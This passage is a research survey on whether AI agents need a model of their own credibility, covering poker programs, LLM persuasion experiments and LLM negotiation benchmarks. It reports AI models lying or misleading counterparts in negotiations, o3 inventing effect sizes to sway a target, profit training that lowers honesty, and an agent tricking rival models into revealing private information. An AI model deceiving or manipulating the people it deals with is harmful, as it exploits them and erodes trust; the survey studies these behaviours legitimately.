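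Brown and colleagues explain the idea with a game in which each player has one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In their altered version, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, a player announces the probability of taking each action with each possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the real card. The players now have the same information, as in chess. A position consists of the public events and 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold. A move consists of 156 probabilities, one for each combination of card and action. They point out that the two versions are strategically identical if everyone's policy is common knowledge.

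ReBeL explicitly represents what an observer would think the agent is holding, which is a second-order belief. But a search that starts from such beliefs can still be exploitable if it treats them as fixed. Brown and colleagues show this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double whenever either player chooses scissors. The best policy is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. Suppose a program moves second, without seeing the first player's move, and estimates that player's policy as 40.01% rock, 39.99% paper and 20% scissors. Its search can then settle on paper every time, and an opponent who knew how the program worked would always play scissors and win two points a game. To avoid this, ReBeL stops its calculation at a random iteration and assumes that everyone is playing the policy from that iteration, which gives its moves the right proportions on average.

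According to Brown and colleagues, every earlier program that searched in such games relied at least partly on the exploitable kind of search. Libratus and Pluribus still beat professionals, even though a fully informed opponent could have exploited this flaw.

ReBeL needs the belief state because of its method, and a different program may not need one to play the same game. Brown and colleagues also tested ReBeL on small versions of Liar's Dice, a bluffing game in which players make claims about hidden dice. With one six-sided die per player, and the same number of rounds of calculation for each method, a perfect opponent could gain 0.002 per game against a complete strategy table but up to 0.024 against ReBeL. So a complete table, where feasible, can do better without using any beliefs during play. A belief state is useful when a table isn't feasible, because it gives a program a compact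 summary from which to calculate a good move.

### Language models in bluffing games

GTO Wizard AI, a more recent commercial poker program, also computes its strategy during play. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) report that it beat Slumbot, the winner of the last computer poker championship, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. They work for the company that sells the program.

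They also had language models play 5,000 hands each against it. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands. The much older GPT-4 lost 136, about twice as much as a player who folds every hand. Provost and colleagues concluded that the models don't seem to consider the range of hands they could be holding. In one common situation before the shared cards are dealt, for example, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with the very best hands, so an attentive opponent could tell from a re-raise that it held one of them.

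A public belief state is designed to prevent this kind of leak. But the experiment doesn't show that the leak made the models lose more, because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents and so can't exploit a predictable one. The measured losses came from moves that are bad even against a fixed strategy. Some of those moves probably resulted from misread cards, since GPT-5.3 got the suits of its own hand wrong about 2% of the time.

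Li and colleagues gave language models something closer to a table. Poker experts wrote rules for about 60 betting patterns and frequency tables for 12 situations that arise before the shared cards are dealt. A simple program shows the model only the entries that fit the current hand. With this help, GPT-5.5 lost 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands to GTO Wizard AI instead of 13.2, without further training or any equilibrium calculation during play. The rules cover when to bluff and with which hands, so the experts had already done much of the reasoning about how a bet looks. The program also interprets the cards for the model and removes poor options, so better bluffing may account for only part of the improvement.

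Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, compared older language models with conventional programs in smaller games. In Leduc hold'em, a simplified form of poker, GPT-4.1-mini won chips from two programs trained by reinforcement learning, but it and every other model lost to a strategy computed by regret minimization. Each pairing played only 100 games, which is few given how much luck the game involves. Dai and colleagues also describe an earlier system, Suspicion-Agent, which prompted GPT-4 to use theory of mind. It also beat one of the reinforcement-learning programs but fell short of the computed strategy. Dai and colleagues instead train a language model to get its moves from an external solver. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) likewise guides a language model with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, in the bluffing game Liar's Poker.

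As in bargaining, a model's written reasoning can contradict its move. Dai and colleagues report a case in which a small model reasoned correctly that its hand was weak and that it should fold, and then raised. *Poker Arena* (2026), another test of language models, uses both bets and written reasoning as evidence, because bets alone cannot distinguish a planned bluff from a careless bet with a bad hand. A quarter of its bluffing score depends on whether the model's written reasoning shows an intention to bluff. But a model could state that intention without estimating how its bet would look to the opponent.

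### Belief about a hand and belief about a character

Even a program with a public belief state lacks a credibility model in the sense used here, because the state contains beliefs about the agent's cards, not its character. Poker theory assumes that the opponent already knows the agent's policy, including how often it bluffs, so she has nothing left to learn about its character. She only has to infer its cards, which change with each deal.

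ReBeL also calculates these beliefs from its own computed policies. Given the same cards and bets, it makes the same calculation whether its opponent thinks it is reckless or thinks it never bluffs. The program represents what a perfectly informed observer would believe, which may differ greatly from what its actual opponent believes.

In principle, a program could treat a player's character as hidden information, like a card in poker. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes a standard construction by the economist John Harsanyi that turns uncertainty about a player into a chance move at the start of the game. Kreps and Wilson's monopolist fits this pattern because chance makes it "strong" or "weak" before the first firm arrives. A public belief state for such a game would include the probability that the agent is strong, or in the van seller's case honest,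 and that would be a credibility model. Such a game is hard to set up for the van seller. The rules of poker specify every possible hand and its odds, but nobody gives the seller a list of the characters a buyer might attribute to it, or how likely she considers each one.

Some card games come closer to the van seller's problem. *The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of deception by language models, uses the two-player game Bluff. A player puts cards face down and claims that they are all of a certain rank, and the opponent either challenges the claim or lets it pass. The players also see a recent history of claims and the results of challenges. An opponent who has just caught the agent lying may therefore doubt its next claim because of that record as well as because of the cards in her own hand. (In games of hidden roles, such as Avalon, players judge one another's loyalty more directly.)

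### Opponents who misjudge the agent

The equilibrium table also earns less than it could against opponents who are wrong about how often the agent bluffs. In the $100 game, an opponent who thinks the agent never bluffs will always fold. The table earns $75 a hand against her, but bluffing with every losing hand would earn $100. An opponent who thinks the agent always bluffs will always call, and never bluffing would earn $100 a hand against her. Neller and Lanctot describe the same effect in ordinary rock-paper-scissors with an opponent who plays rock 40% of the time and each other move 30%. The equilibrium policy breaks even against this opponent, while always playing paper wins 10 cents per $1 game on average.

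Trying to exploit a misjudgment is risky. If the agent thinks she always folds but she actually always calls, bluffing with every losing hand earns only $50. Its guess has to be right more than half the time to beat the table's $75. An opponent who notices the change can also respond to it, and a clever one might fold a few times to encourage reckless bluffs.

Even so, the agent may only need to track how often she folds, not what she thinks of it. A $100 bluff into a $100 pot makes money if she folds more than half the time, so the agent could count her folds and bluff more once the rate is clearly above one half. But it takes roughly 100 bets to distinguish a folding rate of 60% from one of 50%, and the old count becomes misleading as soon as her opinion changes. If she has just caught the agent in an outrageous bluff, an agent with a credibility model could expect her to call more often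 from the next hand on. An agent that only counted folds would have to lose several more bluffs before it adjusted, unless its training had taught it to bluff less after being caught.

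## Can a persuader succeed without modelling how its audience sees it?

A poker player backs bets with money, but a persuader often has only words, so its counterpart's opinion of it ought to matter more. The psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss tested the effect of a source's credibility in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951) by giving students identical articles attributed to different sources. An article on atomic submarines, for instance, was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. Students learned the facts equally well either way, but more of them moved towards an article's position when they trusted its source, though this difference had disappeared four weeks later.

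Every student read the same words, so no article could be tailored to a particular reader's opinion of Oppenheimer or *Pravda*. That opinion still affected how well the article persuaded the reader.

### Labels and warnings

Research on AI sources has produced mixed results. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI rather than a human, especially when the human was described as an expert. In another experiment, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought its author less competent, but they rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it.

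*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) directly measured changes in opinion. In the study, 1,601 Americans read a message by OpenAI's GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, others that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. On average, the messages raised support by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The rise was about one point smaller under the AI label than under the human label, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 points smaller to 0.8 points larger. The AI label and no label gave almost identical results.

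This rules out a large effect of the label, but it doesn't show that credibility is unimportant. About 95% of the readers with the AI label believed it, yet they rated the message as accurate as other readers did. Because both labels also claimed expertise, the experiment changed who readers thought the author was but may hardly have changed how credible they found the author. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies on which few people hold firm views, and their messages argued from evidence, which they suggest may persuade people regardless of who seems to have written it. Older readers did respond less well to the AI label than to the human one, by about three points.

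A warning about a source's loyalties has a clearer effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to change their mind. Beforehand, some read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version added political donations or statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

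Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strong warning it fell by only 0.86, so the warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28% (confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%. A general warning that AI systems may be biased, which didn't name a side, had no detectable effect. People seem to have cared less about whether ChatGPT made mistakes than about whose side it was on, which is closer to the "intentions" part of credibility than to competence.

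DiGiuseppe and Robison gave ChatGPT the question, the person's answer and an instruction to persuade without making up evidence, but didn't tell it about the warning. With the warning, ChatGPT's credibility and results fell while its instructions stayed the same, but it still achieved nearly three quarters of its usual effect. It could have detected that something was wrong, because people who had read the strong warning wrote more and argued more. But the experiment doesn't show whether it treated these replies as distrust of itself or just as objections to answer.

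### Language models as the audience

Experimenters have much more control when the counterpart is also a language model. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model talk to each other, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3. One copy tried to change the other's answer to a question with a single message. The researchers generated that message once for each question and model, then reused it while varying what came before it.

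On 434 disputed yes-or-no questions, the three models changed their answers more often after three rounds of small talk, by an average of 16 to 18 percentage points. The effect was similar whether the persuader joked, gave compliments or asked questions. Prewritten small talk inserted into the conversation increased the rate of changed answers by 9 to 16 points. The small talk was unrelated to the questions and gave the listening model no reason to think the argument was better.

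These gains could come partly from having any earlier conversation, since small talk worked just as well when the persuader had no instructions about building rapport. Another comparison suggests that the relationship itself matters. Some models had no small talk but received standing instructions describing the persuader. The rate rose by 20 points when these instructions described a mentoring relationship, and by about one point when they said only that the other party was an AI.

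Buyl and colleagues also gave the models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure trust between partners. The methods that raised trust scores were not the ones that made models easier to persuade, and the correlations between trust scores and ease of persuasion ranged from weakly positive to moderately negative. An agent that asked such a model "do you trust me?" and treated the answer as its perceived credibility would predict poorly whether its next argument would work.

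*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) reports that language models also gave way more often to a persuader of higher status than to one of lower status. The difference was smaller in GPT-5 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 than in two much smaller models, so a persuader's status may matter less as models improve.

### A game about what the other player knows and wants

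In these experiments, the researchers controlled the counterpart's opinion, and the persuader mostly ignored it. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) instead varied what the persuader knew about its counterpart. They define planning theory of mind as planning how to change what someone does, using an understanding of how beliefs and wants cause behavior. Their persuaders were people and o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that reasons at length before it answers.

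In a game called MindGames, the persuader tries to get another player, the target, to choose a particular one of three proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. The two players also want different outcomes.

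Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, the target currently prefers C, and the target likes safety, speed and trust. The persuader can win by revealing that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. If it also reveals that proposal B increases both speed and trust, the target will choose B. Moore and colleagues built every game so that the persuader has to reveal two particular facts and withhold two others, and loses if it reveals nothing or everything.

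They calculated how often a persuader would win by guessing. If it names n of the nine facts at random, possibly repeating itself, its chance of winning is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance that neither harmful fact is named, and the bracket is the chance that both helpful ones are, given that no harmful one is. Naming more facts raises the bracket but lowers the first factor. The product is highest, at 7.5%, when six facts are named.

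In the "revealed" version of the game, the persuader can see what the target knows and wants. In the "hidden" version, it has to find out. The results were as follows:

| Target | o3, hidden | Humans, hidden | o3, revealed | Humans, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People playing assigned roles | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

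The bot always chooses the proposal that best fits its assigned preferences, given the information it has. It answers questions truthfully but volunteers nothing. When the bot's information and preferences were hidden, o3 did no better than chance. It asked 4.7 questions per game and revealed 5.3 facts, while people asked 6.1 questions and revealed only 2.5 facts. When the bot's information and preferences were shown, o3 did far better than people. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, had found the same pattern in an older OpenAI model, o1-preview, which won 78% of the games when they were shown but did no better than chance when they were hidden.

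Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 matches visible cues to tactics and lacks a causal understanding of minds that it can use to plan. They acknowledge other possible explanations, including that o3 is weak at multi-step planning or poorly suited to such an unhelpful partner. The result also covers only one model, and later models may do better.

### The same tactics on people

In the second experiment, people replaced the bot as targets. Moore and colleagues assigned each person preferences and paid a bonus for choosing the proposal that best met them. When persuaders weren't shown their targets' mental states, o3 now succeeded in 51% of games and human persuaders in 34%. That gap could easily be chance (p = 0.10), because it rests on only 43 and 44 games. But o3 did far better than guessing, while asking fewer than one question every two games.

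Moore and colleagues then worked out what the bot would have done with the same facts. In the hidden games, the facts that o3 revealed would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time. People's choices always served their assigned wants at least as well as the bot's would have, and served them better in 19% of games. Ties explain some of the difference. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot kept its original favourite, but a person could switch to the one the persuader recommended. People also helped by asking for the information they needed, such as which option would do most for the environment.

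The third experiment used people's own values, which Moore and colleagues estimated from a survey, and a persuader could also change what the target wanted. In one printed conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. O3 and human persuaders did about equally well with hidden minds, but with revealed minds o3 won 94% of its games, compared with 54% for people.

The 94% figure represents 17 of 18 games. Moore and colleagues excluded every game in which the target's first choice didn't fit the survey answers, which removed 65 of the 83 games in that group. With the excluded games included, o3 still did significantly better than people in the revealed version, but no longer did significantly better than it had in the hidden version.

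So o3 can persuade people without asking much about what they know or want, but it may still form a picture of them. People volunteer information, and o3's results with revealed minds show that it uses such information well. Volunteered information can't fully explain its success, because the facts it chose would seldom have moved the bot. But o3's failure to draw information out of a silent bot is weak evidence about what it represents when it talks to a cooperative person.

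### What the game leaves out

MindGames covers what the target believes and wants concerning the proposals, but not what the target thinks of the persuader. The bot accepts every disclosed fact as true and doesn't consider whether the persuader is withholding anything. In the 2025 version, Moore and colleagues also prevented persuaders from stating false facts.

One game shows that credibility mattered little against the bot. After a string of failed appeals, o3 described proposal A's effect on safety as a massive 10-point swing and its effects on speed and trust as about 3 points each. The game gives only the direction of each effect, so o3 had invented these figures. A person might have asked where they came from and doubted o3 from then on. The bot had no opinion of o3 to revise, and replied with its stock sentence about being perfectly rational. So a failure to model its own credibility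 doesn't explain o3's 6%, and the human persuaders' 29% isn't evidence that they modelled theirs.

The people who played the target could form an opinion of the persuader, but the experimenters didn't vary that opinion. They also didn't say whether the persuader was a person or an AI. Targets read on-screen instructions to listen to the other player when making their choice, which gave the persuader some credibility before it wrote anything. These experiments don't show whether o3 considered how it came across, or whether doing so would have helped.

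MindGames would test this if its target were more suspicious. Suppose the persuader has praised A and criticised C, and the target infers from its silence about B that it is hiding something good. Silence would then be a mistake, and the persuader could protect itself by volunteering a harmless fact about B. With a trusting target, that would be unnecessary and might even backfire by drawing attention to B. To choose between silence and disclosure, the persuader would need either an estimate of how much the target trusts it or a learned response to signs of suspicion.

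### Persuasion by volume

Outside games, a persuader may not need to choose its facts so carefully. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) analysed about 91,000 conversations in which language models argued for political positions. The prompts and training methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them state more checkable facts. Tailoring arguments to the individual helped too, but only slightly compared with using larger models or further training. The tailoring used each person's initial attitude and reasons, and in some versions details such as age and party, but not what the person thought of the persuader. The small gain is therefore weak evidence about the value of a credibility model.

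Several of the same researchers later compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with an audience of 6,923 people (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). Most of the AI systems, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were about as recent as o3 or newer. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved people's attitudes by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral subject. AI moved attitudes 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

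Hackenburg and colleagues then coached the debaters by training them against the AI that had beaten them and showing them what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They gained one point, which could be chance. Slowing the AI down had a much bigger effect. It normally replied at once with nearly 300 words. When it was limited to about 55 words per message and delayed by about a minute and a half, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

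The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders. This is a correlation, and the limit changed length and speed as well as content, so it doesn't prove that each extra claim adds persuasion. But the finding makes a subtle reading of the audience look less important. Human persuaders who said they relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts did no better than those who relied on facts.

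The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt it had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). In the van example, the buyer seldom caught the lie, so lying did little to lower her opinion of the seller. An AI that modelled its own credibility would therefore have found little damage to avoid. That could change if people checked the claims later and then met the same persuader again.

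The AI systems also didn't have to work out that facts would persuade, because Hackenburg and colleagues told them to provide information. Earlier experiments had shown that this works best, so the reasoning about audiences happened before run time, as with the van seller's written rule. In the final experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, again using a strategy the researchers had chosen. It raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

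Giving many facts may itself have worked partly by making the AI seem credible. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may take the number of arguments as a sign of how strong the case is. They might equally take it as a sign that the persuader knows the subject. When the researchers limited the AI, people rated its arguments about 12 points weaker and reported a similar drop in how much they had learned. If looking well informed helps persuade people, a model that follows the rule "give many facts" benefits from seeming competent without having to estimate how competent it seems.

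The conversations were written exchanges between strangers and lasted a median of 14 minutes. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that AI may have no such advantage over persuaders people already know and trust.

### Credibility without a credibility model

Buyl and colleagues' prewritten small talk is the clearest case of a persuader gaining trust without representing it. Someone wrote the scripts to inspire trust, but both the scripts and the arguments that followed were fixed text, which couldn't track the listening model's assessment of the speaker. Script and argument together still persuaded more often than the argument alone. If whatever changed in the listening model counts as trust, this result refutes the strict reading of "must" for persuasion, as the finished poker tables did for bluffing.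 Hovland and Weiss found a similar effect with human readers, since their articles gained from Oppenheimer's name although a printed page cannot represent its source's credibility.

These results don't show that a credibility model would be useless. ChatGPT lost 28% of its effect when people thought it favoured the other party, and DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't test whether it could have recovered any of that loss. An experimenter could test this by telling the model, in half of the conversations, exactly which warning the person had just read. The model might then begin by admitting the possible bias, or cite economists from the person's own party. In a further group, the experimenter could advise the model to use those tactics without mentioning the warning, to see whether knowing about the warning made any difference.

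## Do language-model negotiators gain from being seen as credible?

People usually lose little by accepting an argument they read or hear. An agent's counterpart in a negotiation bears the losses from her own mistakes, so she has more reason to ask whether the agent is telling the truth, and she can refuse the deal. Success can also be measured more exactly in a negotiation than in an attempt to change someone's opinion.

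Suppose the van seller really has another offer, for $6,000, and the buyer could get an equally good van elsewhere for $8,000. These are their walk-away values, the prices each can get without the other. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the $2,000 gap is the surplus they divide. At $7,000 they split it evenly, and at $7,200 the seller gets 60%.

Each side knows only its own walk-away value, which makes lying tempting. If the seller claims that the other offer is for $7,000 and the buyer believes it, she thinks there is only $1,000 to divide. Splitting that evenly gives a price of $7,500, so the seller gets 75% of the real surplus, $500 more than an even split of it would give.

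When a deal covers several issues, the two sides can also increase the surplus. If a job candidate cares most about the starting date and an employer cares most about salary, both gain when the candidate gives way on salary and the employer gives way on the date.

*PieArena* uses these measures to compare 13 language models. The researchers chose them from 326 candidates, partly by checking whether they would walk away from a sale in which no deal could satisfy both sides. The models negotiated with copies of themselves and with one another in free-form messages for up to six rounds, producing more than 25,000 transcripts. As a baseline, the researchers recorded 167 sessions with business students who were finishing a negotiation course.

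OpenAI's GPT-5 negotiated with the students in two exercises. In the first, it tried to buy a small property from them, and they bargained only over the price. Across 68 deals, it took 60.3% of a $200,000 surplus, or about $120,600. The second was a job negotiation with seven issues, and the students had just been coached in trading one issue against another. GPT-5 took 46.2% of the surplus across 40 deals. The students' slightly larger share could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 44.5% to 62.9%). So GPT-5 can negotiate about as well as trained people, but these figures don't measure whether the students found it credible.

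### Lying more and looking worse

For negotiations between models, *PieArena* adds two language-model judges. GPT-5 counts each side's lies by checking statements against both sides' private instructions. GPT-5.2 reads only the transcript and scores each side from 0 to 100 on integrity, reliability, reciprocity, collaboration and conduct. *PieArena* calls the average of these five scores "reputation", although it reflects a single negotiation rather than a track record. On 96 transcripts that two people also scored, the judges agreed with them fairly well, with correlations of 0.76 for lies and 0.73 for reputation.

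The researchers then took 3,270 deals over jobs and licences and asked which differences between the two sides went with a larger share of the surplus:

| Gap between the two sides | One standard deviation | Associated change in share |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 0.58 per message | +1.9 percentage points |
| Judged reputation | 8 points out of 100 | −1.8 percentage points |

Both results are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001 for each), but they are small. A negotiator that tells 0.58 more lies per message than the other side tells three or four more over six messages. On the van's $2,000 surplus, 1.9 percentage points is worth about $37.

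Lying more is associated with slightly better results, and having a better reputation with slightly worse ones, but the analysis estimates each association while holding the other gap constant. The result for lies therefore compares negotiators whom the reputation judge rated equally, even though one lied more. We would expect this result if perceived credibility helps and the counterpart also missed the extra lies, because the phantom offer works only when the seller seems honest.

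The result for reputation depends on what the judge rewards. Under its instructions, the judge starts each score at 50, raises it when a negotiator volunteers a weakness or acknowledges the other side's costs, and lowers it for one-sided demands and ultimatums. A van seller that admitted nobody else had answered its advertisement would gain points for integrity but lose its best argument for a high price. The smaller share may therefore reflect generous or careless bargaining rather than a penalty for being trusted. The score also comes from an onlooker, whereas what a buyer pays depends on her own opinion of the seller, and she may privately think a polite seller is a fraud.

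The direction of causation is also unclear. The analysis adjusts for which models were negotiating, which accounts for differences in their general skill but not for what happened in a particular negotiation. A model that was losing may have made concessions that made it look cooperative.

Comparisons between models, however, give no sign that a negotiator has to choose between a good reputation and a large share of the surplus, though they rest only on averages for 13 models. Without extra planning steps, GPT-5 took the largest average share (58.2%) and had almost the best reputation score (64.1, against 64.4 for GPT-5.2). When haggling over the price of a job, a setting the analysis of lies excluded, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told about one lie every two messages, more than any other model. It took 41.7% of the surplus, the second-smallest share.

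None of these negotiators had to deal with the same counterpart again, so the results leave out much of the value of being trusted, which comes from later deals. In the van example, a discovered bluff cost the seller $800 on the next sale. The analysis also covers only negotiations that ended in a deal from which both sides gained, so it can't show whether being trusted makes such a deal more likely.

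### Deals that fall through

Suppose a hard bargainer reaches a deal in 60% of its negotiations and keeps 55 of 100 points each time, while a friendlier one reaches a deal in 80% and keeps 45. If a failed negotiation earns nothing, the friendlier bargainer averages 36 points per negotiation and the hard one 33, even though the hard bargainer does better when only completed deals are counted.

A competition run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found this kind of reversal. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, recruited 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so the instructions were what distinguished them. Each agent met every other in negotiations over a chair, a lease and a job, about 120,000 in all. (The version later published in the journal *PNAS* covers more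 than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).)

Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 on how much it emphasised warmth (friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs) and dominance (assertive, competitive pursuit of the agent's own interest). The agents also rated the impression their counterparts had left on them. Unlike the reputation scores in *PieArena*, these ratings came from the other party to the negotiation.

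Warmer agents got better ratings and reached deals more often in all the settings. In the lease and job negotiations, which had several issues, they also earned more points overall. But when Vaccaro and colleagues counted only completed deals, warmer agents earned fewer points and more dominant agents earned more. Warmth therefore helped by preventing breakdowns, not by producing better terms. *PieArena* could have missed a similar benefit, though perhaps not a large one, because its models already reached deals in 79% to 97% of their negotiations.

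One entry, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness and appearances. Other agents routinely walked away from it, and MIT Sloan reports that it struggled to claim value because so many of its negotiations failed. Another entry, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above all, and then to use what it learned from listening to get as much as it could from the deal. It reached deals, won a good share of them and left a good impression.

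The warm agents may have closed more deals for reasons other than credibility. They may simply have asked for less, which would also explain why they earned less from each deal. Making a good impression doesn't guarantee being believed, since a buyer may enjoy talking to a seller and still want to see the rival's offer in writing. Therapist 2.0 used warmth to extract value, so a counterpart that took its sympathy for goodwill would have misjudged its intentions. Participants also wrote their own instructions, and those who wrote warm ones may have written better ones in other ways.

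In a separate part of the competition, people negotiated with the agents, and their ratings correlated at 0.54 with those from AI counterparts. The AI ratings therefore seem to capture something that people notice too, but the correlation doesn't show that warmth would win as many deals from people.

One competition entry claimed a great deal of value by tricking rival models into disclosing their private information, a tactic that does not depend on how those models judge the agent.

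### Lying with better information

Warmth may affect whether there is a deal, but a credible lie should affect the price, as in the example where the seller's false figure was worth $500. Miceli-Barone and colleagues created good conditions for such lies by giving one side information the other lacked. Their buyers and sellers haggled over ten cheap goods. Each negotiator had a private limit, the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would accept. For up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time. Once the buyer's price matched or exceeded the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices.

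In some negotiations, each side knew the other's limit. In others, only one side did, while the other side knew only the range from which the computer had drawn its counterpart's limit. Game theory predicts that the better-informed side will take most of the surplus. A seller who knows that the buyer can pay $2.50 can hold out for slightly less, and a seller willing to lie can also claim high costs that the buyer can't check.

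The opposite happened with all five models, each of which played both roles. The figures are shares of the available surplus, counting failed negotiations as zero:

| Model | Buyer's share when both know both limits | Uninformed buyer's share | Uninformed seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 67% |
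| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 64% |

Suppose a rice seller would accept as little as $1.50 and a buyer would pay up to $2.50, so an even split would be $2.00. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles and only the seller knew both limits, the average result corresponded to a price of about $1.79. When only the buyer knew both limits, it corresponded to about $2.18.

The informed agents got the worse deal even though they had better information and lied or misled. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that could have accepted $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price. GPT-5.2 judged the agents' honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against the agent's own interest). The informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true statements.

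Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the misstatements were not credible enough to move the price. If so, the informed agents would have gained from being more believable. But the judge also scored how readily the uninformed agents accepted claims, on a scale where 2 means weighing them critically and 3 means tending to trust them. Their averages fell between 2.2 and 2.7, so they were, if anything, slightly too trusting. Disbelief is therefore an unlikely explanation for the informed agents' losses.

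The offers themselves may explain more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues observe that the informed side tended to concede towards an ambitious price set by the uninformed side. A low bid contains no factual claim for the seller to doubt, and under these rules it also lowers the midpoint. *LLM Rationalis?*, which compares people with four language models, likewise finds that the models opened at extremes of the range of possible deals whatever their bargaining power, whereas people adapted to the situation and inferred their opponent's position. An agent that doesn't adjust to its own bargaining power may not adjust to its credibility either.

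Comparing the five models doesn't show whether honesty increases earnings, because each model bargained only with itself, so whatever it gained in one role it lost in the other. All five therefore earned almost the same, although Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest average honesty score, 1.11, against about 1.36 for the three highest.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents for profit, which gives a clearer comparison because the agent changed while its counterpart stayed the same. After a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, was trained this way as a seller, the average price against an untrained buyer rose by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the training method. The seller's honesty score fell by up to 0.72. With the more effective method, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average by trading.

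The dishonesty may not have caused the extra profit. The researchers also trained a single model to play both roles against itself. In one published example, its messages were nearly the same bland pleasantries as before training, but it proposed prices beyond what the other side could accept. They conclude that the offers caused the damage, not the language. In that case, the model learned to take more from its counterpart without becoming more believable. This strategy may not work for long against people, who can leave, and even between copies of the trained model it led to fewer deals and a smaller total gain.

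### Planning around the counterpart

A negotiator might still do better by thinking about its counterpart before each message. *PieArena* tested this by adding two private steps, each with its own written instructions. The first keeps a summary of the offers so far and the counterpart's concessions, resistance, limits and apparent priorities. It must mark each entry as stated by the counterpart or guessed. The second uses this summary to set a goal for the next message, choose tactics and draft an offer.

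In negotiations between different models, the added steps raised the judged reputation of 10 of the 13 models. GPT-5's score rose from 64.1 to 66.4, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 63.2 to 66.2. The scores of Grok-3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and ERNIE 4.5 fell slightly.

*PieArena*'s appendix instructs the agent to consider what its counterpart wants and can accept, but not what the counterpart thinks of it. This takes some theory of mind, but the agent doesn't need a model of its own credibility. The closest the appendix comes to requiring one is a planning rule to give brief reasons when doing so "strengthens credibility or advances value". An agent can follow this rule, like the van seller's written rule, without estimating how credible it currently seems. It could still use the summary to note that the buyer had doubted its other offer.

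A simpler possible explanation for the improvement in judged reputation is that the agent understood its counterpart better. An agent that has worked out which issues matter to its counterpart can ask better questions and propose trades that suit both sides, and the reputation judge rewards this behavior.

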